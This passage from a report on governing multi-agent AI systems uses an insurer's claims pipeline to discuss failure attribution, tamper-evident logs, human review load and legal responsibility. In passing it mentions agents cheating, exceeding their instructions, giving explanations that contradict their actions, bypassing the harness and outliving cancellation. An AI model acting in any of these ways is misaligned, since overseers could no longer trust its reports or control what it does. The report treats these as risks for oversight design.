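The Who&When logs also have a basic weakness, which is that they contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from such a log. The collection that they built to fix this, TraceElephant, is no easier, even with full records:

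| Method | Captain-Agent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, knowing the right answer to the task | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, without the right answer | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| *ReCast* | 35.7% | 27.0% |

These figures are step accuracies. Chen and colleagues let their investigator rerun parts of the task, while *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to recognise faulty steps. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping is the answer when a decisive step is hard to find in a complete record. I think these results count against that view, because the investigators had the complete record and still missed about two steps in three.

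Mistakes made early in a run are the hardest to find. On Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third, yet most of the failures happened early. A bad plan may look sensible until much later, when another agent can't carry it out. An automatic investigator is therefore likely to blame a sub-agent for a problem that the orchestrator created.

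Scores vary so much between collections that a single figure means little. *ReCast* found the right step in 84.1% of cases on another collection, AFTraj-2K. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) says methods already score close to the maximum on the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, and tests only the 1,750 multi-agent text runs. Some of these collections also contain accidental clues to the right answer. Researchers planted some of the errors in Who&When Pro, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed their locations. *Structural Baselines Matter* warns that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labelled step usually falls, and proposes reporting only the improvement over a guess based on position alone.

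For now, an insurer could use an AI investigator to suggest where a person should look first. The insurer shouldn't change a template or blame a team based only on the investigator's answer.

### How often is coordination to blame?

Reid and colleagues cite a finding that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems comes from miscoordination. The source is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts studied runs from seven systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups, covering how people specified the system, how the agents worked together, and how the system checked its results. A model then did most of the labelling for a larger set of 1,642 runs.

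The exact share of failure labels that describe miscoordination depends on the version of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of 36.9%, from just over 200 runs. In the larger set, the six kinds of miscoordination add up to about 32%. One run can have several labels, so neither figure means that a third of failed runs would have succeeded with better coordination.

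The largest of the six kinds, at 13.2% of all labels, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. This can mislead other agents, but an agent working alone can make the same mistake. The other five kinds make up about 19% of labels and include withholding information, drifting from the task and failing to ask for clarification. The fraud checker's missing address belongs in this group, and an auditor can find that sort of failure only if the log includes what each agent received.

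### Harm that no single step caused

Suppose a fraudster submits ten claims within a few minutes, each with a $1,900 invoice from the same invented shop. Each fraud checker looks up the shop in the claims history and finds nothing, because the other nine claims aren't there yet. If the shop has a convincing website, each web searcher reports that the shop exists. The insurer loses $19,000 even though every agent followed its instructions.

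Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and argue that a firm can attribute such harm only to the participating agents as a group. That is accurate but doesn't help prevent the next loss. *Global Coherence* (2026), which studies how a team can be wrong even when every agent in it is right, suggests a more practical approach. In its experiments, making some part of the system responsible for the missing information removed the failures, while changing how the models reasoned did not. For the insurer, that part would be a shared list of pending claims that every fraud checker can read.

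If investigators always had to name one step, a firm would miss that some failures have several causes. For this reason, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets a failed run have several failure-inducing steps, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one cause. An investigator should also be able to answer that no step was at fault.

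### What a complete log can't settle

A log can include the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees valued this highly, and the paper describes such traces as a "gold-mine" for debugging. But the reasoning is also an output of the model. It may leave out what led to the action, or the action may contradict it, as in the mismatches Cemri and colleagues found.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's answer can leave out information the model has. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the faulty step in a log from a model's internal activations as it read the log. For one small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best of three ways of asking the model found it in 14.3%. The probe had learned from labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from knowing where faulty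 steps tend to be. The seven models they probed were also small, and the task was to find a faulty step rather than explain the model's own behaviour. I still think this is a reason not to treat an agent's explanation as a full account of what it did.

An auditor can check some explanations against the rest of the log. If the fraud checker wrote that it had compared the addresses, but the web searcher never returned one, the explanation is false. The auditor has no such check for an explanation of why it left the address out of the handoff. Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each agent inferred from the messages it received. This would help locate misunderstandings, but it would also rely on the model's own account.

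Could the insurer just run the claim again with the address included? A single rerun proves little, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. It is better to repeat both versions many times and compare how often they fail:

effect = P(wrong payment without the address) − P(wrong payment with the address).

If the wrong payment happened in 18 of 20 reruns without the address and in 2 of 20 with it, that would be convincing evidence that the missing address caused the error. Counts of 11 and 9 would leave the cause uncertain.

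The reruns also have to reproduce the conditions of the original day. By the time of the audit, the shop's web page may have changed, someone may have edited the template, and the provider may have retired the model. The harness can replay the search results it saved, but the corrected version would search for the name and address together, and the log has no results for that search. The insurer also has to disconnect the payment system before any rerun, or it could pay the claim again.

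In Chen and colleagues' tests, reruns raised the average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, equivalent to six more of the 220 runs. The gain is small, but the investigator mostly replayed single steps, and a more thorough search might do better.

### Signed and append-only records

All of this depends on the log being genuine. Someone who wanted to hide a mistake could edit the entry for minute 3 so that it includes the address. An append-only log is meant to prevent this by allowing new entries but no changes to old ones. One common way to make changes detectable is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

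hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. If someone edits entry 3, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The harness can also sign the fingerprints with a secret key, which shows that they came from the key's holder.

An administrator who controls both the log and the key could still rewrite everything from entry 3 onwards, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The insurer can make this much harder by sending the latest fingerprint to a separate system every minute. A rewritten or shortened log would then not match the copy. The administrator could still change anything added since the last copy without causing a mismatch.

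These methods show that an entry hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, not that the entry is true. If the fraud checker returns "shop verified", a signature proves only that it returned those words. The chain also can't reveal actions that the harness never logged, such as a payment that an agent made through a command line the harness didn't watch. To find those, the insurer has to compare its log with records from other systems. A payment in the bank's records with no matching entry in the log means that something bypassed the harness.

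A detailed log creates a privacy risk. For claim 311, it could hold the claimant's address, medical details and previous claims together. Limiting each agent to one claim protects privacy less if many engineers can read every agent's input. The insurer should restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the claims history, and keep passwords and access tokens out of the log.

Deleting private data conflicts with keeping an unbroken chain. The insurer can resolve most of this conflict by storing the text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the log. If it later deletes the text, the chain remains valid, and an auditor can still see that an agent received a message at minute 3. But a fingerprint alone may not hide short or predictable text, because someone could compute the fingerprints of every amount up to $2,000 and see which one matches. The insurer can prevent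 this by adding a long random number to each text before computing its fingerprint, then deleting the number along with the text. Once both are deleted, the auditor can no longer find out whether the message included the shop's address.

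## Human review and legal responsibility

No employee at the insurer looked at the $1,900 payment on claim 311 before it was sent. The firm could have asked a person to approve the templates, the orchestrator's plan, each new sub-agent or the payment itself. These options differ in how much work they create and what the reviewer sees.

### Where a person can approve

| Approval point | Reviews | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer doesn't see |
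|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Five, plus later edits | Standing instructions, model and tools | The task message written for each instance |
| Orchestrator's plan | 1,000 a day | The intended steps | Steps that agents add later, such as the web search |
| Each spawn | 4,000 a day | The child's instruction, context and permissions | What the child goes on to do |
| Each payment | 1,000 a day | Payee, amount and attached evidence | Whatever the agents left out of the evidence |

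Approving every spawn seems the most thorough option. At 30 seconds each, it would take

4,000 × 30 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours

of review a day. If one person can review carefully for six hours of a shift, the insurer needs six people. They can't all work in the daytime either. Spawns arrive at about 167 an hour around the clock, and one reviewer can handle at most 120, so two people have to be on duty at every hour. Meanwhile each sub-agent waits, including a payment drafter whose own work takes 30 seconds.

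Even then, the reviewers would probably have missed the mistake on claim 311. The request to create the web searcher contained a shop's name, one search tool and an ordinary instruction. To notice the missing address, a reviewer would have had to compare the request with the claim file. If that took two minutes per spawn, reviewers would need 133 hours to check each day's spawns.

The orchestrator's plan to read the invoice, check the shop and draft the payment contained no mistake. Plans still deserve attention, because early errors can persist. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a three-stage system, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. But a reviewer who approves a plan has not approved the messages that agents write while carrying it out.

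Payment approval would have worked on claim 311 if the reviewer had seen the address on the invoice next to the address the search found. The reviewer could then have rejected the request in seconds. A reviewer who sees the note "shop verified" is likely to approve the payment quickly. The harness should take the evidence from the original records, because the orchestrator's summary had already left it out.

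The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends sending reviewers short approval requests that make the risk clear, not long logs. For complicated cases, it suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan before work starts. For high-risk actions, a firm can ask the reviewer for a written reason with each approval or rejection. IMDA also wants the system to refuse an action by default when no supervisor is reachable.

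Approving a range of actions in advance is another way to reduce the load. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's collection of case studies, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs one authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms.

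The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has suggested something similar. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) set out NIST's case for giving agents a firm basis in identity management. According to a Japanese account of that post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST gives the example of a "flight plan" that a person approves beforehand and that limits what the agent may do. The insurer's plan for a claim might allow one payment, to the shop on the invoice, once an agent has matched the address.

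A standing approval can also cover more than the person intended. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks for approval before it edits files, and that approval lasts for one session. An approval to run a command can last for the whole project. For example, a developer might approve a command that fetches a web page, and the agent might later add a second instruction to the same line. CodeBuddy can ask again, but only if its monitoring flags the changed command as suspicious.

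### Why review gets worse with volume

Adding reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem, because people review less carefully when almost everything they see is acceptable. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers come to trust the system and stop forming their own view of the task, which researchers call automation bias. They add that repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and that over the years reviewers may also lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. @IT reports that NIST compares the effect to the way people approve login prompts on their phones without reading them, and warns that it weakens accountability, since the record still shows that a person agreed.

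Suppose 1% of the insurer's spawns, or 40 a day, are faulty. A reviewer who approves every spawn would be right 99% of the time and finish early, and nothing in the daily figures would look wrong.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take. A low rejection rate or very short review times may indicate that people are approving without thinking. But good agents would also produce a low rejection rate. If 1% of proposals to create an agent are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% and a careless one rejects none, and a manager can't easily tell which rate is right for a given week.

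The insurer can tell the two cases apart by inserting requests it knows to be faulty and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend using both invented failures and replays of real near misses. For the replays, they suggest having someone review the case with plenty of time to establish the right answer, then comparing that answer with what reviewers decide at normal speed.

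The results also give an estimate of what slips through. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and reject 24 genuine faulty spawns in a day, the true number is about

24 ÷ 0.6 = 40,

so they missed about 16. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Small tests are also imprecise. Catching 12 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 69%. The harness has to block the planted requests even when a reviewer approves them, or the test itself could send a false payment.

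Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk, and track how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour and time spent on each request. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the agents set the pace and the reviewers try to keep up. Neither Reid and colleagues nor IMDA proposes a number for the limit, so the insurer would have to find its own by raising the load until reviewers catch a smaller share of the planted errors.

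They also recommend having people handle some cases from start to finish, to preserve their skills. If the insurer's employees processed 20 claims a day by hand, they would know what a normal repair invoice looks like, and the firm could compare its agents' decisions with theirs.

A second model that reviews the fraud checker's work may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model's agreement with the fraud checker is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion. Software that looks up the shop in an official business register would be a better second check, because it doesn't share the model's mistakes.

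### Sorting by risk and reversibility

The insurer can keep reviewers' workload manageable by sending them only the cases where a mistake would be serious or permanent. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments and outgoing messages, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent.

Dayos, a business software company, gave IMDA an example from its own IT support desk. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

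| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Accounting codes, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

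Dayos doesn't report how many mistakes the agent made, so the example shows a workable but unproven method. It is also doubtful that access requests belong among the fully reversible cases. An engineer can withdraw access in a moment but can't make an employee forget a document they have already read. The insurer's web searches can't be fully undone either, since a search term can disclose a claimant's name.

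The insurer has more time to review payments than most irreversible actions, because payments wait in a queue until 5 p.m. Besanson proposes basing the timing of escalation on this kind of window, so that a person has to answer while the action can still be undone. A payment drafted at 11:58 a.m. leaves five hours for review without holding up any agent. One drafted at 4:58 p.m. leaves two minutes, so the payment system should hold it until the next day unless someone has approved it.

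Suppose the insurer has a person review every payment above $1,500 and every first payment to a shop, and these rules select 130 of the day's 1,000 payments. The insurer adds a random 2% of the rest, about 17. At three minutes each, the 147 reviews take a little over seven hours, compared with 33 hours for reviewing spawns, even though each payment gets six times as long as each spawn. Both rules would have selected claim 311.

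A fraudster who learns of the $1,500 threshold can stay below it by submitting invoices for $1,400, and the check for new shops applies only once per shop. The random sample helps, as would a rule that adds up all payments to the same shop over a month. The rules also have to run in software that the agents can't influence, because an orchestrator that chose which payments to escalate could leave out those that most needed review.

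Reviewers need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues want them to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo work that hasn't yet taken effect. If a faulty template led to ten bad payments, a reviewer who could only reject payments one at a time would have to reject all ten separately.

### Approving each agent doesn't approve the system

Suppose the insurer tests its five kinds of agent separately and each does its job correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils a claim, the whole tree succeeds in

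0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

of cases, which means about 49 bad claims a day. Even this assumes that the agents fit together, which separate tests can't establish.

Reid and colleagues conclude that a group of individually safe agents does not necessarily make a safe system. For example, the fraud checker might return "no evidence of fraud" when the claims database is unavailable, which is literally true, and the orchestrator might create a payment drafter whenever the report doesn't contain a warning. Each agent passes its own test, but together they pay every claim that arrives during a database failure. Agents also behave differently around other agents, as the experiments on the spread of cheating showed.

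Testing the system means running the full tree in a sandbox, with the permissions and software it will have in use, for long enough that errors can build up. Reid and colleagues would start with few agents and a narrow range of actions, then expand gradually. They would also inject faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a delayed reply or contradictory results from two tools, and measure whether the system contains them or makes them worse. In the example above, switching off the claims database for an hour would expose the problem.

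City Developments, a Singapore property company in IMDA's case studies, had an outside firm test whether its agents leaked data between departments. The testers logged in with seven accounts that had different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about subjects outside those rights. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This comparison can reveal a leak that would be missed by checking each agent's log separately, since each agent may have passed on only part of the answer.

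A test with no failures does not rule out frequent failures in use. If 300 runs of the whole agent tree produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of runs. At 1,000 claims a day, that could still mean up to about ten failures a day. To show that the rate is probably below one a day, the insurer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, on cases that resemble real claims. It could gather some of this evidence in use by starting with claims under $200. Singapore's government technology agency took a similar approach with coding agents, first giving them only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

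Any change to the system weakens the earlier evidence. IMDA recommends a review when a firm changes a model or tool, when the business changes or when performance drops. It would allow a lighter process for small changes, such as refinements to a prompt. Treating prompt refinements as small is questionable for agent trees, because a single added sentence made cheating much more common in the cheating experiments. A firm could keep the lighter approval process for a prompt change and still rerun its tests of the full tree, which takes computing time but little human attention.

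According to Reid and colleagues, risk departments often can't approve such a system because a conventional assessment lists every activity beforehand, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Many projects therefore remain experiments, or go ahead only after the firm has restricted them to routine tasks. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing an agent the way a firm assesses an apprentice, giving it more freedom as evidence accumulates. But they point out that, unlike an apprentice, an AI system can't be sanctioned or made to answer for what it did, so a person still has to answer for it.

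### Responsibility for an instance nobody approved

A person approved most of the insurer's sub-agents only in general, by approving a template, a limit or a whole system that covered them. Responsibility for such a sub-agent means that a named person or organisation must explain what the sub-agent did, put right any harm and change the system to prevent the harm from recurring.

One way to find the responsible person is to go back from the instance to the nearest human decision:

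| How the instance came to exist | Nearest human decision |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator used an approved template | Approval of the template and of the right to use it |
| The orchestrator composed the agent within set limits | Approval of the limits |
| The harness allowed a spawn that broke the limits | The decision to put that harness into service |
| An agent wrote a new template and used it | Permission for agents to write templates |

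Tracing responsibility for a harm always leads to someone, but not always to someone who could have prevented it. People have proposed or could propose at least five answers to the question of who should be responsible, and each has some merit.

| Who should answer | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the orchestrator | Can see the whole tree, stop it and change its permissions | May not control the templates or the harness, and may own the system only on paper |
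| Author of the template | Wrote the instructions that every instance repeats | Can't foresee each task message, and may have left the firm or be a model |
| User who gave the task | Chose the goal and supplied the authority | Usually can't see the sub-agents; on claim 311, software started the work when the claim arrived |
| Deploying organisation | Chose to use agents, benefits from them and can compensate people | Doesn't identify who inside the firm has to act |
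| Vendor of the model or harness | May be the only party able to fix a fault in its product | Didn't choose the task, the permissions or the checks on payments |

The case for holding the user responsible is stronger when the user has delegated the work. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. An employee who tells a coding agent to delete old files has made a decision worth tracing. The claimant on claim 311 only asked the insurer to pay a repair bill, and it would be perverse to hold the claimant responsible for how the insurer checked it.

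For outsiders, the deploying organisation is the most sensible party to hold responsible. A shop or claimant who suffers harm can't find out which sub-agent made the mistake and shouldn't need to. Legal decisions so far support this, although they concern simpler systems. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It is hard to see why a firm that can't shift responsibility onto a chatbot could shift it onto a web-search agent that its own orchestrator created.

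The vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, also in 2024, a US federal court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted on the employer's behalf when it assessed job applicants, but didn't decide who was liable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The insurer would have the clearest case for recovering money from a vendor if the harness was at fault, for example if a cancelled payment drafter kept working after the software had reported that it had stopped. The contract would probably decide how much the insurer could recover.

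Blycha and colleagues argue that a firm couldn't escape liability by claiming that nobody could have predicted what a particular sub-agent would do. In the negligence cases they cite, the kind of harm had to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. They reason that because agents have publicly exceeded their instructions before, it is foreseeable that another will. They conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve agents without limits on their authority and a way to revoke it. This is their reading of existing law, mostly from Australia, Britain and the United States, not a ruling about agent trees.

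Negligence still requires someone to show that the firm was careless, whereas under strict liability the firm would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether whoever is responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for everything its sub-agents do. This rule would spare victims from reconstructing events inside someone else's system and would give firms a reason to create fewer agents. Blycha and colleagues object that firms currently have no practical way to manage or insure such a risk, so the rule could discourage them from using agents at all. They propose their own registration scheme as the remedy, so they have some interest in reaching that conclusion.

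A firm should make more than one person responsible for an AI system. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, divides responsibility for a report-writing system with three agents. The owner of the use case is accountable for human oversight and for whether the firm should use the system for this purpose. A technology risk team advises on controls, an engineering team builds and monitors the agents, and the people who use a draft must check it. Under a similar division at the insurer, the engineers would add an address field to the handoff after claim 311, and the owner of the claims system would decide whether to suspend payments to new shops until they had finished.

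The insurer should assign these roles before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues want accountability to attach to positions fixed in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single decisive agent afterwards. Investigators often pick the wrong step even from a complete log, so a firm that waited for the investigation could easily blame the wrong team. The drawback of fixed roles is that the owner of the claims system will sometimes answer for an engineer's mistake, which is unfair unless the owner has the power to refuse a system that the engineers can't explain.

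### What current rules cover

The EU AI Act is binding law. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. NIST has one project on agent identity and another on security controls. AIUC-1 is a private standard that firms can certify their agents against.

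| Rules or guidance | Status | On sub-agents or delegation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with most of the relevant duties limited to high-risk systems | No rule on agents that create agents |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Names sub-agents as an unsolved problem for identity systems |
| NIST's paper on agent identity | Draft for public comment | Asks how to handle delegation; doesn't mention sub-agents |
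| NIST's ten principles for agent identity | Guidance in a blog post | Each agent should be traceable to whoever launched it |
| NIST's multi-agent security controls | Proposed, with no draft | Describes agents that cooperate, not agents that create others |
| AIUC-1 | Private standard, mandatory only for those who adopt it | Requires logging of the full chain of execution |

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to high-risk systems, many of which are classified as high-risk because their use is on a list. For private insurance, the list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Paying repair claims isn't on it, so the insurer's claims tree is probably exempt from these duties. They would apply to a similar tree that set the price of health policies.

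The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds a tree of agents for its own use would be both.

| Subject | What the Act requires for high-risk systems | Consequence for an agent tree |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The provider builds a system that can record events automatically throughout its life | The creation and ending of sub-agents are natural events to record, though the Act doesn't list them |
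| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider designs the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | People don't have to approve each spawn, but a stop that leaves orphans running would be hard to defend |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent people with authority, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | Claude Code's default of 30 days for transcripts would be too short |
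| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | The provider collects data on performance and, where relevant, studies interaction with other AI systems | The duty is clear if sub-agents count as other systems, and less so if they count as parts of one |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. A firm that made two tired reviewers approve 4,000 new agents a day could therefore fall short of effective oversight, even though a person approved each one.

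Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date that binds a firm therefore depends on the Act as amended, which may differ from the original timetable.

The Act doesn't directly address whether a newly composed sub-agent is part of the system the provider assessed or a change to it. But it defines a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment. This is roughly a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider determined in advance and documented don't count.

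By that test, a fraud checker made from a documented template is part of the assessed system, however many instances run, because the provider planned for it. An agent that the orchestrator composes during a task is a harder case. If the provider documented the permitted tools, models and purposes, and tested the system across that range, there is a good argument that the new agent was also planned. That argument would be much weaker if the assessment mentioned only "additional agents as needed", because an assessor would have nothing to test.

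Suppose the insurer's health-pricing system creates a sub-agent with access to applicants' social media, and no document mentions that access. This looks like a change to the system, possibly a substantial one, even though no employee decided to make it. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a deployer "makes" a modification when the vendor's orchestrator creates the sub-agent by itself. The cautious course is to have the harness refuse any sub-agent outside the documented range, so that the question doesn't arise during a task.

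Besanson proposes turning obligations such as Article 14 into checks that the software runs before, during and after an action. These checks could provide better evidence than a written policy, but Besanson cautions that they don't certify legal compliance, since a person still has to decide whether each one expresses the obligation correctly.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework as guidance on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. The framework deals with sub-agents more directly than the EU Act or NIST's drafts do. In it, IMDA warns that current authentication systems struggle with "recursive delegation scenarios where agents spin up multiple sub-agents". Until better standards exist, IMDA recommends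 giving each agent a unique identity from a central system, and permissions that don't exceed those of the person who authorised it.

Some of this advice is difficult to apply to an agent tree. IMDA wants permissions to be "non-transferable" by default, but an orchestrator that creates a fraud checker has to pass some authority on. Token exchange could meet both needs, because the orchestrator never hands over its own credential. The limit based on a person's permissions is also hard to apply to claim 311, because software started the work and no individual authorised it. The insurer would have to choose a role, perhaps a junior claims handler, and use that role's permissions as the limit.

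The framework also leaves a gap in accountability. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Under the first option, the web searcher would be tied to the fraud checker, and the fraud checker to the orchestrator. Unless the orchestrator's entry names a person or department, these records don't identify anyone who can be held accountable. Elsewhere IMDA is clear that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable, so a firm that follows the whole framework should name a person or department in that entry.

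IMDA doesn't specify whether creating a sub-agent triggers a change review. Its technical triggers are changes to models and tools, and creating one from an approved template involves neither. Composing an agent with an untested combination of tools is closer to a tool change. IMDA's general advice is to match the review to the risk, which would support letting agents from approved templates run and requiring approval for agents with untested tool combinations.

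### NIST's work and AIUC-1

NIST began its identity project in February with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task, how to handle authority that an agent uses on someone's behalf, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's approval. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. These are the right questions for the insurer. The insurer's system is in scope because the project starts with agents inside one enterprise and leaves untrusted outside agents for later. However, the draft does not mention agents that create other agents.

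More than 600 responses followed, and in October NIST published ten principles, which Booth (2026) introduced in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Under the principles, access should also be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise.

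When agents create other agents, "whoever launched it" could mean the parent agent or the person who started the first one. A record that names only the immediate parent would fit the wording but wouldn't identify a person. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, which would give firms working examples to copy but wouldn't bind a private insurer.

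NIST's security controls are further behind. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains general controls for computer systems, and NIST is preparing versions of it, called overlays, for particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes a multi-agent version, but by late October 2026 the only draft was an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence", not because the controls cover more capable systems.

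NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an earlier page of the same project, describes the multi-agent case as "multiple agents working in concert" with limited human supervision. That fits the insurer's tree while a claim is running, but it omits how the agents came to exist, who set their permissions and what happens to them when their parent ends. A future draft may cover these points. For now, a firm that uses SP 800-53 has to work out for itself how controls written for user accounts apply to a payment drafter that lasts 30 seconds.

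The AIUC-1 standard makes execution-chain logging mandatory, according to Reid and colleagues, who describe it as a record of each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate results. No law requires the insurer to adopt the standard, but a large customer or the insurer's own underwriter could make certification a condition of a contract. The insurer would then have to keep these logs even though its claims system is probably not on the EU's high-risk list.
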